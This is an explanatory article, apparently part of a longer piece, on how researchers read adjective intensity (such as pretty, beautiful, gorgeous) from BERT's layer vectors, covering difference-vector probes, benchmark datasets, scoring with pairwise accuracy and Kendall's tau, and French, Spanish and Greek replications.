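# Testing language models for word meaning: adjective intensity and the limits of layer-by-layer probes

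## What are adjective intensity, model layers and probes?

Adjective intensity is how far along a scale an adjective places something. *Pretty*, *beautiful* and *gorgeous* all describe beauty, in increasing strength, and English speakers can easily put them in order. Reference works mostly leave this order out. WordNet, a large lexical database, lists *acceptable*, *great* and *superb* all as synonyms of *good*, as de Melo and Bansal pointed out in *Good, Great, Excellent* (2013). But ordinary text contains some evidence of the order. De Melo and Bansal found "good, but not great" 24,492 times in a Google collection of phrase counts from nearly a trillion words of web text. The phrase makes sense only if *great* is stronger than *good*.

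A program that learns from text could therefore pick up the order. *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous* (Garí Soler and Apidianaki, 2020) tests whether BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, had done so. It examines the vectors (lists of numbers) that BERT computes for each adjective before producing its output. BERT is small and old compared with the models of 2026, but anyone can download it and inspect those vectors, which is impossible with a model that a company offers only as a service.

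### Scalar adjectives and half-scales

A scalar adjective places a thing at some degree on a scale. *Warm* and *hot* are on the scale of temperature, and *likely* and *certain* are on that of probability. Other adjectives, such as *wooden* and *chemical*, are relational. Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021) explain in *Scalar Adjective Identification and Multilingual Ranking* that relational adjectives come from nouns, have no antonyms and sort things into classes. A rough test for a scalar adjective is whether it works after *very*. *Very hot* sounds normal, but Kennedy and McNally (2005), in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, mark "That bomb is very atomic" as odd. The test misses some scalar adjectives, such as *enormous*, which also sounds odd after *very* but clearly ranks above *big*.

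In Kennedy and McNally's semantic theory, a gradable adjective contains a measure function, which maps an object to a degree on an ordered scale. For *expensive*, that degree is the object's cost. Someone who calls an object expensive claims that its cost exceeds a standard. The standard depends on a comparison class, the set of similar things under discussion, so a tall child is much shorter than a tall tower. Kennedy and McNally give the example "The Mars Pathfinder mission was expensive." This is false in a conversation about space missions, because the mission was cheap for a space mission, but true in a conversation about things named Pathfinder, which include compasses and mountain bikes. Some adjectives have a fixed standard. *Empty*, for example, requires only that a container have nothing in it.

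Because the standard for an adjective changes with what it describes, intensity is a relation between words on one scale and does not correspond to a fixed measurement. *Hot* is more intense than *warm* for both soup and weather, though hot weather is cooler than warm soup. Context also determines which scale applies. Garí Soler and Apidianaki give the example of *hot*, which lies between *warm* and *scalding* for a drink, between *pretty* and *sexy* for a person, and above *interesting* for a topic.

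A full scale runs from one opposite to the other, as in *hideous*, *ugly*, *pretty*, *beautiful*, *gorgeous*. Researchers usually split it where the polarity changes and order the adjectives on each side by intensity. One half-scale then runs from *ugly* to *hideous*, and the other from *pretty* through *beautiful* to *gorgeous*. Splitting the scale avoids questions that have no good answer, such as whether *freezing* is more intense than *steaming*. Two words on a half-scale may also tie, as *spotless* and *immaculate* do, both being stronger than *clean*.

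Within a half-scale, a stronger adjective entails a weaker one, but not the reverse. An *awesome* view is also *good*, but a good view need not be awesome.

Using the weaker word can nevertheless suggest that the stronger one does not apply. A listener who hears "It is likely to rain" may conclude that rain is not certain, because a speaker who was sure could have said so. Linguists call this inference a scalar implicature. Some weak words suggest it far more often than others, a variation known as scalar diversity. Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024), in *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity*, contrast *likely*, which tends to suggest *not certain*, with *good*, which tends not to suggest *not excellent*. Across the scales that psycholinguists have tested on human readers, the rate at which readers draw the inference ranges from 4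 to 100 percent. A model that always draws it is therefore as far from human usage as one that never does. For this reason, *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) requires a match with human usage item by item, and *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for a gradual slope in accuracy across items.

### From a sentence to layers of vectors

A language model first splits a sentence into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. For example, the multilingual version of BERT splits the Spanish adjective *fantástico* into *fant* and *ástico*. The model then looks up a starting vector for each token. In the smaller of the two standard BERT models, this vector is a list of 768 numbers.

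BERT and nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs a new one per token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of models, describe the work of a layer as two additions. An attention module gathers information from other tokens in the sentence and adds it to the vector. A multi-layer perceptron, a small network that treats each token separately, then transforms the result and adds its own output. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the vectors *h* after layer ℓ are

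h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

The vector after layer 9 is therefore the starting vector plus everything the nine layers have added. Information that enters early can remain in the sum through the last layer, so it is hard to say which layer a piece of information is located in.

A word's representation is its vector at a given layer in a given sentence. If the model has split the word into pieces, researchers usually average the pieces' vectors. Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021) also tried leaving out the last piece, reasoning that it is often a suffix with grammatical information.

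The smaller BERT model has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its developers trained it to predict masked (hidden) words in a text from the words on both sides, so its vector for *hot* in "a hot topic" can take *topic* into account. A left-to-right model such as GPT-4 learns to predict the next token, and its vector for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. English adjectives usually come before their nouns, so this model's vector for *hot* can't reflect whether the next word is *topic* or *drink*. When researchers compare the two kinds of model on the same sentences, the left-to-right model's vector for an adjective therefore usually reflects less context.

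Before transformers, researchers usually represented a word with a static embedding, a single vector that stays the same in every sentence. *Hot*, for example, has one vector whether it describes a drink, a person or a topic. Two well-known methods, word2vec and fastText, learn these vectors from which words appear near each other in large bodies of text. Static embeddings remain useful as a baseline. If they rank adjectives by intensity as well as BERT's layers do, then BERT's use of context has contributed little to the result.

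To compare two vectors, researchers mostly use cosine similarity. It multiplies the vectors number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the products of the matching components sum to 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Each vector has length 5, so the cosine is 24/(5×5) = 0.96, and they point in nearly the same direction. Doubling a to (6, 8) leaves the cosine at 0.96, because the cosine depends only on direction. The cosine is 0 between (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at right angles, and −1 between (3, 4) and (−3, −4), which point in opposite directions.

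### Probes, and four claims to keep apart

A probe is a procedure that reads a chosen property from a model's representations. Many probes are small classifiers, often logistic regressions, that learn from labelled examples to predict the property from a representation vector. Others, such as the difference-vector method, use no classifier. This method averages the differences between the vectors of strong and mild adjectives on the same scales to get an intensity direction, then ranks adjectives by the cosine between their vectors and that direction. Lin and colleagues call both kinds direct probing. In what they call indirect probing, a researcher gives the model a prompt and judges its answer, which tests the model's behaviour without examining its representations.

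A small experiment by Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021) shows that the conclusion drawn from a probe can depend heavily on how its score is interpreted. They took 443 scalar and 443 relational adjectives, computed BERT vectors for each in ten sentences, and trained a logistic regression classifier to tell the two groups apart. With vectors from layer 9, which did best on a separate development set, the classifier correctly labeled 94.6 percent of the adjectives it had not seen. With fastText vectors, which have no layers and do not vary with context, it correctly labeled 92.9 percent.

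The result supports the claim that the distinction is decodable, meaning that a specified kind of probe can recover it from the representation. But part of the score may come from something other than scalar meaning, since the relational adjectives were rarer on average and a classifier given only word frequency reached 66.9 percent. A trained classifier may also learn the task from its training examples. Researchers check for this with selectivity, which is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a matched task with random labels.

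A peak at layer 9 shows only that this probe did best there, not that the distinction is located there. Each layer adds to what it receives, so the information may have arrived much earlier and stayed readable. The fastText score makes that likely, because most of the distinction is evidently available from the word's identity alone.

A probe's accuracy cannot show whether the model uses the distinction, because a vector can contain information that none of the later computation depends on. Causal evidence of use comes from an intervention, in which a researcher changes the representation inside the model and observes what changes downstream. Barez and colleagues likewise argue that probing shows what information a representation contains, and that a claim about its role in the computation needs causal evidence.

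The last claim is that the model shows the distinction in its behaviour. Suppose someone asks whether a man was a successful ruler and gets the reply "Oh, a tremendous ruler". The reply means yes, because *tremendous* is at least as strong as *successful*. A model that interprets such replies correctly across many adjectives, with no other cue to the answer, shows that it can use intensity in a task that matters to readers.

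Showing that one of these claims is true does not show that the others are. Correct behaviour implies that the needed information is somewhere in the computation, but not which layer supplies it or whether a simple probe could find it. A probe may fail because the information is in a form it cannot detect. Information that a probe can decode may also not affect the output as expected. Lin and colleagues concluded that the models they tested encode rich information about scales and intensities but match human scalar diversity poorly. They tested models from 2023 and earlier, including BERT and GPT-4, so the scores are weak evidence about models from 2026, but any model could encode information without applying it.

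### Three English datasets

To say whether a ranking is right, researchers need an order to compare it with. Three English datasets supply most of these.

| Dataset | Half-scales | Pairs | Example, mild to strong | Who set the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEMELO | 87 | 548 | soft, quiet, inaudible, silent | Two native speakers |
| CROWD | 79 | 330 | fine, remarkable, spectacular | Crowd workers, three per pair |
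| WILKINSON | 21 | 61 | damp, moist, wet | 200 crowd workers |

To build DEMELO, de Melo and Bansal started from pairs of antonyms in WordNet and the adjectives related to each. They divided each set into its two opposite halves, then split the halves further so that each group held only words linked, directly or through other words, by phrases like "good but not great". Two native English speakers ranked the words in each group by intensity. They could remove words that did not fit and rank words as equal. They agreed on 78.0 percent of pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 2013 paper reports 88 groups and 569 pairs. Later papers use 87 groups and 548 pairs, of which 524 are distinct, because the same pair can appear on more than one half-scale.

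Cocos, Wharton and colleagues created CROWD for their 2018 paper, *Learning Scalar Adjective Intensity from Paraphrases*, because they needed adjectives from a large database of paraphrases. According to the paper's *Supplemental Material*, crowd workers first judged whether pairs of adjectives describe the same attribute, then sorted the adjectives that did into clusters. Three workers then compared every pair within a cluster and judged whether one adjective was weaker than, equal to or stronger than the other. Their agreement was moderate (kappa 0.53), and the team kept only adjectives that the workers ordered unanimously and consistently. The 2018 paper lists 293 pairs and later work lists 330, most likely because the 2018 paper counts repeated pairs once, as it does for DEMELO.

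Wilkinson and Oates (2016), in *A Gold Standard for Scalar Adjectives*, had crowd workers choose the words as well as order them. They showed 500 workers three prompt words, such as *huge*, *small* and *microscopic*, and asked for similar adjectives. A statistical model then selected the words for each scale, giving more weight to workers whose lists resembled those of others. Another 200 workers dragged the words into order. This produced 12 full scales, one of which consists of the quantifiers *few*, *some*, *several* and *many*, which most grammarians no longer count as adjectives. Cocos and colleagues later divided the 12 scales by hand into 21 half-scales, nine of which have just two words. The half-scales contain 61 pairs in total, so each pair accounts for 1.6 percentage points of a model's accuracy.

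People disagree with some of the orders in all three datasets. In *Learning Scalar Adjective Intensity from Paraphrases*, five crowd workers judged every pair again, and their answers matched the official order 65 percent of the time on DEMELO and 70 percent on CROWD and WILKINSON. That is low for CROWD in particular, because it keeps only unanimous orders. A model with 75 percent accuracy may therefore agree with a dataset more often than a casual human judge does, and some of the pairs counted as its errors will be ones on which people disagree.

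### Scoring a ranking

Pairwise accuracy is the share of adjective pairs whose relation (weaker, stronger or equal) a method predicts correctly. Suppose the correct order of a half-scale is *good*, *great*, *awesome*, and a method returns *good*, *awesome*, *great*. The method correctly places *good* below both *great* and *awesome*, but it reverses *great* and *awesome*. It gets two of the three pairs right, so its pairwise accuracy is 2/3, or 0.67.

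Kendall's tau uses the same pairs but subtracts the number in the wrong order from the number in the right order, then divides by the total. With two pairs in the correct order and one reversed, tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. A perfect order scores 1, a fully reversed order scores −1, and random guessing averages 0, compared with 0.5 for pairwise accuracy. Many papers also report Spearman's rho, which correlates the words' predicted positions with their correct ones.

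Pairwise accuracy and Kendall's tau treat ties differently. In CROWD, *scary* and *frightening* are tied, and *terrifying* is above both. A method that ranks them *scary*, *frightening*, *terrifying*, from weakest to strongest, gets one of three pairs wrong because it separates the tied words, so its pairwise accuracy is again 0.67. The usual version of Kendall's tau, tau-b, does not count the tied pair as a reversal and only adjusts the denominator, which gives 2/√(3 × 2) = 0.82.

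The difference matters for any method that ranks words by cosine, because two cosines are almost never exactly equal and the method therefore gets nearly every tied pair wrong. *Learning Scalar Adjective Intensity from Paraphrases* reports 58 ties among the 524 distinct pairs in DEMELO, so a method that never predicts a tie can score at most 89 percent. In CROWD, which has 43 ties among 293 pairs, the maximum is 85 percent. WILKINSON has no ties, so a perfect score is possible.

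## How is an adjective's intensity read from a layer of BERT?

Garí Soler and Apidianaki use two methods to rank the adjectives on a half-scale. For both, they put every adjective on the half-scale into the same ten sentences and collect BERT's vectors for it. The first method compares each adjective's vector with that of the strongest adjective on the half-scale. The second, the difference-vector method, compares it with an intensity direction derived from other half-scales. Neither method trains a classifier, so a correct ranking can't be the result of a classifier learning from labelled examples.

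### Earlier ways to rank adjectives

Before BERT, most methods looked for explicit evidence of order in text. De Melo and Bansal searched web text for 15 phrase patterns. In eight of them, such as "X, but not Y" and "not just X but Y", the weaker word comes first. In the other seven, such as "not X, just Y", the stronger word comes first. They left out "X, not Y" because people write both "good, not great" and "great, not good". Their score for two adjectives *a* and *b* is

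score(a, b) = [(W(a, b) − S(a, b)) − (W(b, a) − S(b, a))] / (count(a) × count(b))

Here W(a, b) is the share of all occurrences of the weak-first patterns that have *a* before *b*, and S(a, b) is the same share for the strong-first patterns. A positive score means that *a* is the weaker word. Dividing by the words' own counts keeps words from getting high scores just because they are common.

Many pairs occur in none of these phrases. De Melo and Bansal therefore used an optimization program that places all the words of a group on a line, in the order that best agrees with the pair scores. If *a* is weaker than *b* and *b* is weaker than *c*, the program can order *a* and *c* without a phrase that contains both. It correctly placed *terrifying* above *creepy* and *scary*, although the phrase counts gave no direct evidence for this order. Phrase counts alone got 48.2 percent of pairs right,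 and the program raised this to 69.6 percent.

Other methods use a lexicon, a list that gives each word a number for its sentiment, and take the distance from zero as the word's intensity. SO-CAL, a hand-compiled lexicon, gives 2,826 adjectives a whole number from −5 to 5. *Atrocious* has −5 and *unlikable* −3, so *atrocious* is more intense. De Marneffe, Manning and Potts (2010), in *Was it good?*, built a similar list automatically from about 1.4 million film reviews with star ratings. They shifted the ratings to centre them on zero, then computed the average rating at which each word appears. *Great* scored 1.1 and *superb* 2.18, while *bad* scored −1.47 and *awful* −2.5. This works for praise and blame, but film ratings are little help in ordering *damp*, *moist* and *wet*.

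*Learning Scalar Adjective Intensity from Paraphrases* added a third kind of evidence. If a database lists "really hot" as a paraphrase of *scalding*, then *hot* is probably weaker than *scalding*. The team extracted 36,756 paraphrases of this form and combined them with the phrase patterns and SO-CAL. For each pair, their system checked the sources in order and used the first one that had any evidence. Coverage was the main difficulty. The phrase patterns covered 48 percent of the pairs in DEMELO but only 11 percent in CROWD, and SO-CAL covered about a third of each dataset.

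Word vectors avoid this difficulty, because any two words with vectors can be compared. Kim and de Marneffe (2013), in *Deriving adjectival scales from continuous space word representations*, drew a line between the static embeddings of two antonyms and found the words nearest to points along it. Between *furious* and *happy*, the nearest words were *angry* a quarter of the way along, *unhappy* at the midpoint and *pleased* at three quarters. Between *cold* and *hot*, they were *mild*, *warm* and *sticky*, so the order is only approximate. The method also needs an antonym, and it gives a scale from one opposite to the other without directly ranking the words on one side.

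The idea of a direction comes from research on gender bias. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, subtracted the word2vec vector for *he* from the one for *she* and measured how far each occupation's vector pointed along the difference. *Homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist* were at the *she* extreme, and *maestro* and *skipper* were at the *he* extreme. The positions correlated with crowd workers' judgments of which occupations are stereotypically male or female (Spearman's rho 0.51).

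Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a single pair of words gives a noisy direction. *Man*, for example, is also a verb and an exclamation, so the difference between *woman* and *man* reflects more than gender. They therefore took ten pairs, including *she* and *he*, *woman* and *man*, and *daughter* and *son*, and computed the first principal component of the ten differences, the direction that accounts for most of the variation among them. Garí Soler and Apidianaki apply the same idea to intensity, using differences such as *gorgeous* minus *pretty*, but they simply average them.

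### Ten sentences for each half-scale

BERT's vector for an adjective depends on the sentence around it. If *pretty* came from a sentence about a garden and *gorgeous* from one about a car, their vectors would differ partly because of the different topics. To avoid this, the two researchers compare adjectives only in sentences that are otherwise identical. Such sentences rarely occur naturally, so the researchers create them by substituting one adjective for another.

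They start with ukWaC, a large collection of web text, and look for up to 1,000 sentences containing each adjective on a half-scale. They then replace the adjective in each sentence with every other adjective on the half-scale, so a sentence with *thick* yields two new sentences, one with *dense* and one with *impenetrable*. They also switch between *a* and *an* where the new adjective requires it. They repeat the procedure with Flickr 30K, a set of captions that crowd workers wrote for 31,783 photographs. Captions seemed promising because they describe everyday scenes in neutral terms and seldom contain the emphasis that makes a stronger or weaker word sound wrong.

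Two filters then remove unsuitable sentences. The first removes sentences that name a kind of thing and give examples of it, as in "deceptive software such as viruses". Replacing *deceptive* with *fraudulent* would put viruses in a different category.

The second filter uses context2vec, a neural network from 2016 that computes one vector for a sentence with a gap in it and another for a word that might fill the gap. The cosine between the two indicates how well the word fits. For each sentence, the researchers compute this cosine for every adjective on the half-scale, then keep the ten sentences whose cosines have the lowest standard deviation.

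A low standard deviation means that the adjectives fit a sentence about equally, whether well or badly. For the half-scale *wrong*, *immoral*, *sinful*, *evil*, the filter kept the web sentence "I believe that war is immoral", in which all four words work. It also kept the caption "This boy was on the wrong end of this snowball fight", where *sinful* makes no sense. The researchers also tested the filter on 500 pairs of sentences for which human annotators had suggested substitutes. It picked the sentence that suited all the substitutes better in 59.4 percent of pairs, compared with 50.6 percent for always picking the first. The filter is weak, but this mattered little because randomly chosen sentences gave almost the same rankings.

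The researchers then run the sentences through the smaller standard BERT model and record the adjective's vector at each layer, averaging the vectors of the pieces if BERT has split the word. A half-scale of three adjectives gives 30 vectors per layer, one for each adjective in each sentence. The researchers compute each ranking below from a single layer's vectors and repeat it for every layer.

### Similarity to the strongest adjective

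The first ranking, which the paper calls BERTSIM, takes the strongest adjective on the half-scale as given. For every other adjective, it averages the cosine similarity to the strongest one across the ten sentences. The higher its average, the more intense an adjective ranks.

In an invented example, each word's vector has two numbers, the first for beauty and the second for intensity. Let *pretty* be (4, 1), *beautiful* (4, 2) and *gorgeous* (4, 4). The cosine between *pretty* and *gorgeous* is 0.86, and the cosine between *beautiful* and *gorgeous* is 0.95, so the method correctly ranks *beautiful* as more intense than *pretty*. In a real BERT vector, no single number stands for beauty or intensity.

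The method has two limitations. Someone has to choose the strongest adjective in advance, which is already part of the answer. The cosine also reflects every kind of similarity between two words. An adjective may be close to *gorgeous* because it is nearly as intense, or because it describes the same things or appears in the same style of writing.

### The difference-vector method

The second ranking needs no reference word from the half-scale it ranks. It begins with other half-scales, for which the strongest and mildest adjectives are known. For a half-scale *s* with strongest adjective *e* and mildest adjective *m*, let v(e, c) be BERT's vector for *e* in sentence *c*. The difference vector for the half-scale is the average over its ten sentences:

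d(s) = (1/10) × Σ [v(e, c) − v(m, c)]

Averaging d(s) over all the half-scales in the source dataset gives the intensity direction *d*. The method then ranks the adjectives on a new half-scale by their cosine with this direction:

intensity(a) = cos(v(a), d)

Subtraction is supposed to remove what the two adjectives share. *Gorgeous* and *pretty* both concern beauty, so most of what their vectors encode about beauty should cancel, leaving the difference in intensity. Other differences remain, such as how formal each word is and how often people use it. Averaging over half-scales reduces the differences that vary from pair to pair, but it can't remove a difference that most pairs have in common. If strong adjectives are usually rarer than mild ones, for example, the direction will partly represent rarity.

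The source and test data must not share the words that define the direction. If *gorgeous* helped to define the direction, the direction would contain part of the vector for *gorgeous*, and that alone would make the cosine between the two high. Garí Soler and Apidianaki therefore take the direction from one dataset and test it on another. Before testing a DEMELO direction on CROWD, they drop every DEMELO half-scale whose strongest or mildest adjective also occurs in CROWD. Adjectives in the middle of a DEMELO half-scale can occur in both datasets, because the calculation doesn't use them.

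In the invented example, *gorgeous* minus *pretty* is (4, 4) − (4, 1) = (0, 3). Beauty has cancelled completely, and only intensity is left. (A real test would take the direction from other words.) The cosines with this direction are:

| Adjective | Vector | Cosine with (0, 3) | Dot product with (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| pretty | (4, 1) | 0.24 | 3 |
| beautiful | (4, 2) | 0.45 | 6 |
| gorgeous | (4, 4) | 0.71 | 12 |
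| good | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 3 |

The cosines put the first three adjectives in the correct order. However, *good* gets the same cosine as *gorgeous*, although its intensity is only 1, like that of *pretty*. A cosine depends on how large the intensity part of a vector is relative to the rest. The rest of the vector for *good* is small in this example, so a small intensity is enough to turn the vector toward the intensity direction. The cosines therefore do not show whether a word on one scale is more intense than a word on another.

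The same thing can happen within a half-scale. An adjective at (10, 5) would tie with *beautiful* even though its intensity is more than twice as high, because the two vectors point the same way. The ranking is reliable only if the adjectives on a half-scale are about equal in everything except intensity.

The last column shows the dot product, which leaves out the division by the vectors' lengths. In this example it correctly gives *good* the same value as *pretty*. Garí Soler and Apidianaki tried the dot product on BERT and got rankings very similar to those from the cosine, so differences in length within a half-scale seem to have little effect. They did not test comparisons between scales, and equal dot products in real vectors do not necessarily mean equal intensity.

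### Scores on the three datasets

The table gives pairwise accuracy. The row for difference vectors from a whole dataset shows the best result on each test dataset across the possible sources for the direction and both the web and caption sentences. The other two BERT rows use only the web sentences.

| Method | DEMELO | CROWD | WILKINSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the strongest adjective | 0.591 | 0.646 | 0.913 |
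| Difference vectors from a whole dataset | 0.646 | 0.739 | 0.934 |
| Difference vector from *awesome* minus *good* | 0.653 | 0.709 | not tested |
| Best combination in *Learning Scalar Adjective Intensity from Paraphrases* | 0.653 | 0.639 | 0.754 |

Each BERT score is for the layer that did best in that test, usually one in the upper half of the model. Choosing the layer after seeing the results makes the scores somewhat higher than they would be on new data.

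The first row also covers fewer pairs than the others. The method takes the strongest adjective as given, so the researchers leave it out of the scoring, and a half-scale of two adjectives has no pair left to rank. This removes 26 of the 79 half-scales in CROWD and 9 of the 21 in WILKINSON. The score of 0.913 on WILKINSON comes from only 12 half-scales with 23 pairs, of which the method got 21 right. The reduced sets do not seem much easier or harder than the full ones, since ranking by word frequency scores about the same on both. The advantage of difference vectors on DEMELO and CROWD is therefore probably real, but on WILKINSON the two methods are too close to tell which is better.

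The fourth row also draws on more than one system. The best combination used phrase patterns and SO-CAL on DEMELO, and added paraphrases on the other two datasets. BERT's vectors did clearly better than these combinations on CROWD and WILKINSON. On WILKINSON, the difference-vector method ordered 57 of the 61 pairs correctly, compared with 46 for the older system. It needed no list of phrases, sentiment scores or paraphrases, but it did need some half-scales with a known strongest and mildest word.

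The older methods compare better with BERT on DEMELO. Combining patterns with SO-CAL gives a pairwise accuracy of 0.653, against 0.646 for BERT, and a Kendall's tau of 0.609, against 0.431. De Melo and Bansal's original program also scored higher than BERT, with 69.6 percent accuracy on a slightly larger version of the dataset. Phrase patterns have an advantage on this dataset because de Melo and Bansal used the same patterns to decide which adjectives belonged together. On CROWD, where the patterns were not used to group the adjectives, they reach a tau of only 0.203 on their own.

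The method needs few examples, which is perhaps its most surprising result. A direction from the single pair *awesome* and *good* does about as well on DEMELO as one from a whole dataset, and only slightly worse on CROWD. The paper describes DEMELO as containing a half-scale from *good* to *awesome* and does not mention removing it for this test, so a few of the 548 pairs may have been unfairly easy.

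The choice of pair matters, though. With *horrible* minus *bad*, accuracy fell to 0.611 on DEMELO and 0.648 on CROWD. Adding *ancient* minus *old*, *gorgeous* minus *pretty* and *hideous* minus *ugly* to the first two pairs raised it to 0.650 and 0.700. Garí Soler and Apidianaki suggest that BERT has better vectors for *good* and *awesome* because those words appeared more often in its training data. In Google's phrase counts, *good* occurs 276 million times and *bad* 65 million. They add that frequency can't be the whole explanation, because the negative pair worked better than the positive one with word2vec vectors.

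### Why ties lower the scores

DEMELO is difficult partly because 44 percent of its half-scales contain ties, compared with 30 percent in CROWD and none in WILKINSON. A ranking by cosine nearly always gets ties wrong.

Ties make up about 11 percent of the pairs in DEMELO, so they account for only part of the errors. The difference-vector method gets 65 percent of all pairs right, so it must put about 24 percent in the wrong order. The older system has nearly the same accuracy but a much higher tau. Tau penalizes a reversed pair more than a pair wrongly treated as equal, while pairwise accuracy counts both errors the same, so the older system must reverse far fewer pairs. Many of its errors are pairs that it treats as equal for lack of evidence.

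To let their method predict ties, Garí Soler and Apidianaki treated two neighbouring adjectives as equal if their cosines differed by less than 0.01. This helped little. On DEMELO, the best accuracy fell from 0.646 to 0.644, while tau rose from 0.431 to 0.452. On WILKINSON, which has no ties, the best accuracy fell from 0.934 to 0.902, or by two pairs.

A fixed threshold works poorly because some adjectives that differ in intensity have very similar cosines, and some that are equally intense do not. The threshold can also give inconsistent results. If three adjectives have cosines of 0.200, 0.207 and 0.214, the middle one ties with both of its neighbours, but the outer two differ by more than the threshold of 0.01. The result then depends on where the comparison starts, and the researchers started from the mildest word.

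### Indirect answers to yes/no questions

The paper also tests whether the rankings help interpret replies such as "It was a great ad" to the question "Was it a good ad?" The examples come from de Marneffe and colleagues, who collected them from CNN interviews and a set of telephone conversations. Thirty crowd workers judged what each reply meant, and the most common judgment became the correct answer. In 125 examples, the question and the reply contain different adjectives. The workers found two of these uncertain, and of the remaining 123, 85 mean yes and 38 mean no.

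Under a hand-written rule, the answer is yes if the adjective in the reply has a cosine with the intensity direction at least as high as that of the adjective in the question, and no otherwise. Cosines that differ by less than 0.01 count as equal, and a negation in the question or reply reverses the answer. BERT supplies only the vectors for the two adjectives, so the test measures how useful those vectors are with this rule. It does not show whether BERT itself can interpret the reply.

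The best version, with a direction from WILKINSON, reached an accuracy of 0.740. Always answering yes gives 0.691, so the rule got 91 answers right instead of 85. Even this small gain came from the best of 12 versions, which differ in the source of the direction and the sentences. Four of the 12 did no better than always answering yes. However, accuracy understates the rule's advantage, because it doesn't show that always answering yes gets every "no" case wrong. The F-score, which gives the two answers equal weight, is 0.725 for the best version and 0.409 for always answering yes.

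Garí Soler and Apidianaki report that their method outperforms all earlier systems, the best of which was Kim and de Marneffe's at 0.728. But Kim and de Marneffe's system was scored on all 125 examples, so 0.728 means it got 91 right, the same number as theirs. It could return "uncertain" only if a word lay exactly on the boundary between yes and no, so it almost certainly missed both of the uncertain examples. The two systems would then be tied on the other 123. On this task, the 2020 method using BERT's vectors did no better than a different rule applied to static embeddings in 2013.

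The difference between the rules may explain why. For the question "Is Obama qualified?" and the reply "I think he's young", Kim and de Marneffe looked up the antonym of *qualified* and checked whether the vector for *young* was closer to *qualified* or *unqualified*. It was closer to *unqualified*, so the answer was no, which agreed with the crowd workers. Their rule doesn't need the two adjectives to be on the same scale, and the antonym lets it tell positive words from negative ones.

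The rule that uses the intensity direction, as the paper describes it, doesn't check whether two adjectives are opposites. If someone asks whether an idea is good and is told it is terrible, the rule outputs "yes" whenever *terrible* has a higher cosine than *good*. The rule also compares adjectives from different scales, such as *qualified* and *young*, and this kind of comparison fails for *good* and *gorgeous* in the invented example.

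## Do the results hold for other languages, models and contexts?

The 2020 results come from one small English model and from vectors averaged over ten sentences. Later studies tested other languages, models and inputs. The difference-vector method still ranks many adjectives correctly, but it sometimes barely beats simple baselines, and presenting the adjectives differently can reverse the conclusion about a model.

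### French, Spanish and Greek

In 2021, Garí Soler and Apidianaki published translations of DEMELO and WILKINSON into French, Spanish and Greek. The translators saw each adjective together with the rest of its half-scale, which narrowed down its meaning. In Spanish, *hot* became *caliente* next to *warm*, but *picante* next to *zesty* and *spicy*. Some adjectives had no good equivalent and others had several, so DEMELO has 448 pairs in Spanish and 590 in French, compared with 548 in English. The paper doesn't mention asking speakers to rank the translated words again, so some apparent errors may come from words whose intensity changed in translation.

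For each half-scale, the researchers took ten random sentences from OSCAR, a multilingual collection of web text, and substituted the adjectives as before. Because adjectives in these languages agree with their nouns, the researchers used only sentences with the adjective in its unmarked form. They took the intensity direction either from the other dataset or from a single pair, *perfect* minus *good* (*parfait* minus *bon* in French). They applied the method to a separate BERT-type model for each language, to multilingual BERT and to fastText. As a baseline, they ranked words by frequency, treating rarer words as more intense.

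The table shows the best pairwise accuracy for each model across the two directions and, for the BERT models, across layers.

| Dataset | Language | Single-language BERT | Multilingual BERT | fastText | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEMELO | English | 0.651 | 0.609 | 0.637 | 0.575 |
| DEMELO | French | 0.610 | 0.559 | 0.573 | 0.602 |
| DEMELO | Spanish | 0.670 | 0.618 | 0.656 | 0.585 |
| DEMELO | Greek | 0.589 | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.596 |
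| WILKINSON | English | 0.918 | 0.836 | 0.852 | 0.754 |
| WILKINSON | French | 0.642 | 0.701 | 0.642 | 0.567 |
| WILKINSON | Spanish | 0.814 | 0.797 | 0.712 | 0.576 |
| WILKINSON | Greek | 0.750 | 0.691 | 0.706 | 0.676 |

On WILKINSON, the better BERT model beats both fastText and frequency in every language, though it leads fastText by only three to six pairs. On DEMELO, BERT's lead is small in French and disappears in Greek, where frequency scores 0.596 and the best BERT result is 0.589. The two are practically tied in Greek, about four pairs apart out of 557, even though the comparison favours BERT, whose score is the best of 12 layers and two directions, while frequency has only one ranking. For Greek, then, DEMELO provides no evidence that the vectors contain more about intensity than word frequency does. The paper also states that static embeddings beat BERT on this dataset, but its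 scores support this only for the single-pair direction (0.575 against 0.564).

Garí Soler and Apidianaki suggest that ties lower the French scores. In French, 58 percent of the DEMELO half-scales contain a tie, compared with 45 percent in English. Multilingual BERT did worse than the single-language models everywhere except on French WILKINSON, perhaps partly because its vocabulary of word pieces suits English best. For example, it splits the Greek word *γιγάντιος* (*gigantic*) into five pieces, while the Greek model uses three. The best layer also differed between languages.

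More recent work on several languages tests models' answers to prompts rather than their layers. Gao, Ding and Liu (2025), in *MASP*, told 11 models that a 120 cm plant is tall and an 80 cm plant is short, then had them judge whether plants of other heights were *tall*, *very tall* or *slightly tall*. They asked people similar questions in Chinese and English. For *very*, the answers of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, correlated with people's at 0.80 in English but only 0.32 in Chinese. GPT-4o, a much larger model from the same year, reached 0.82 and 0.90. A weak result in a second language may therefore reflect a particular model's training more than the language itself.

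### Telling scalar adjectives from relational ones

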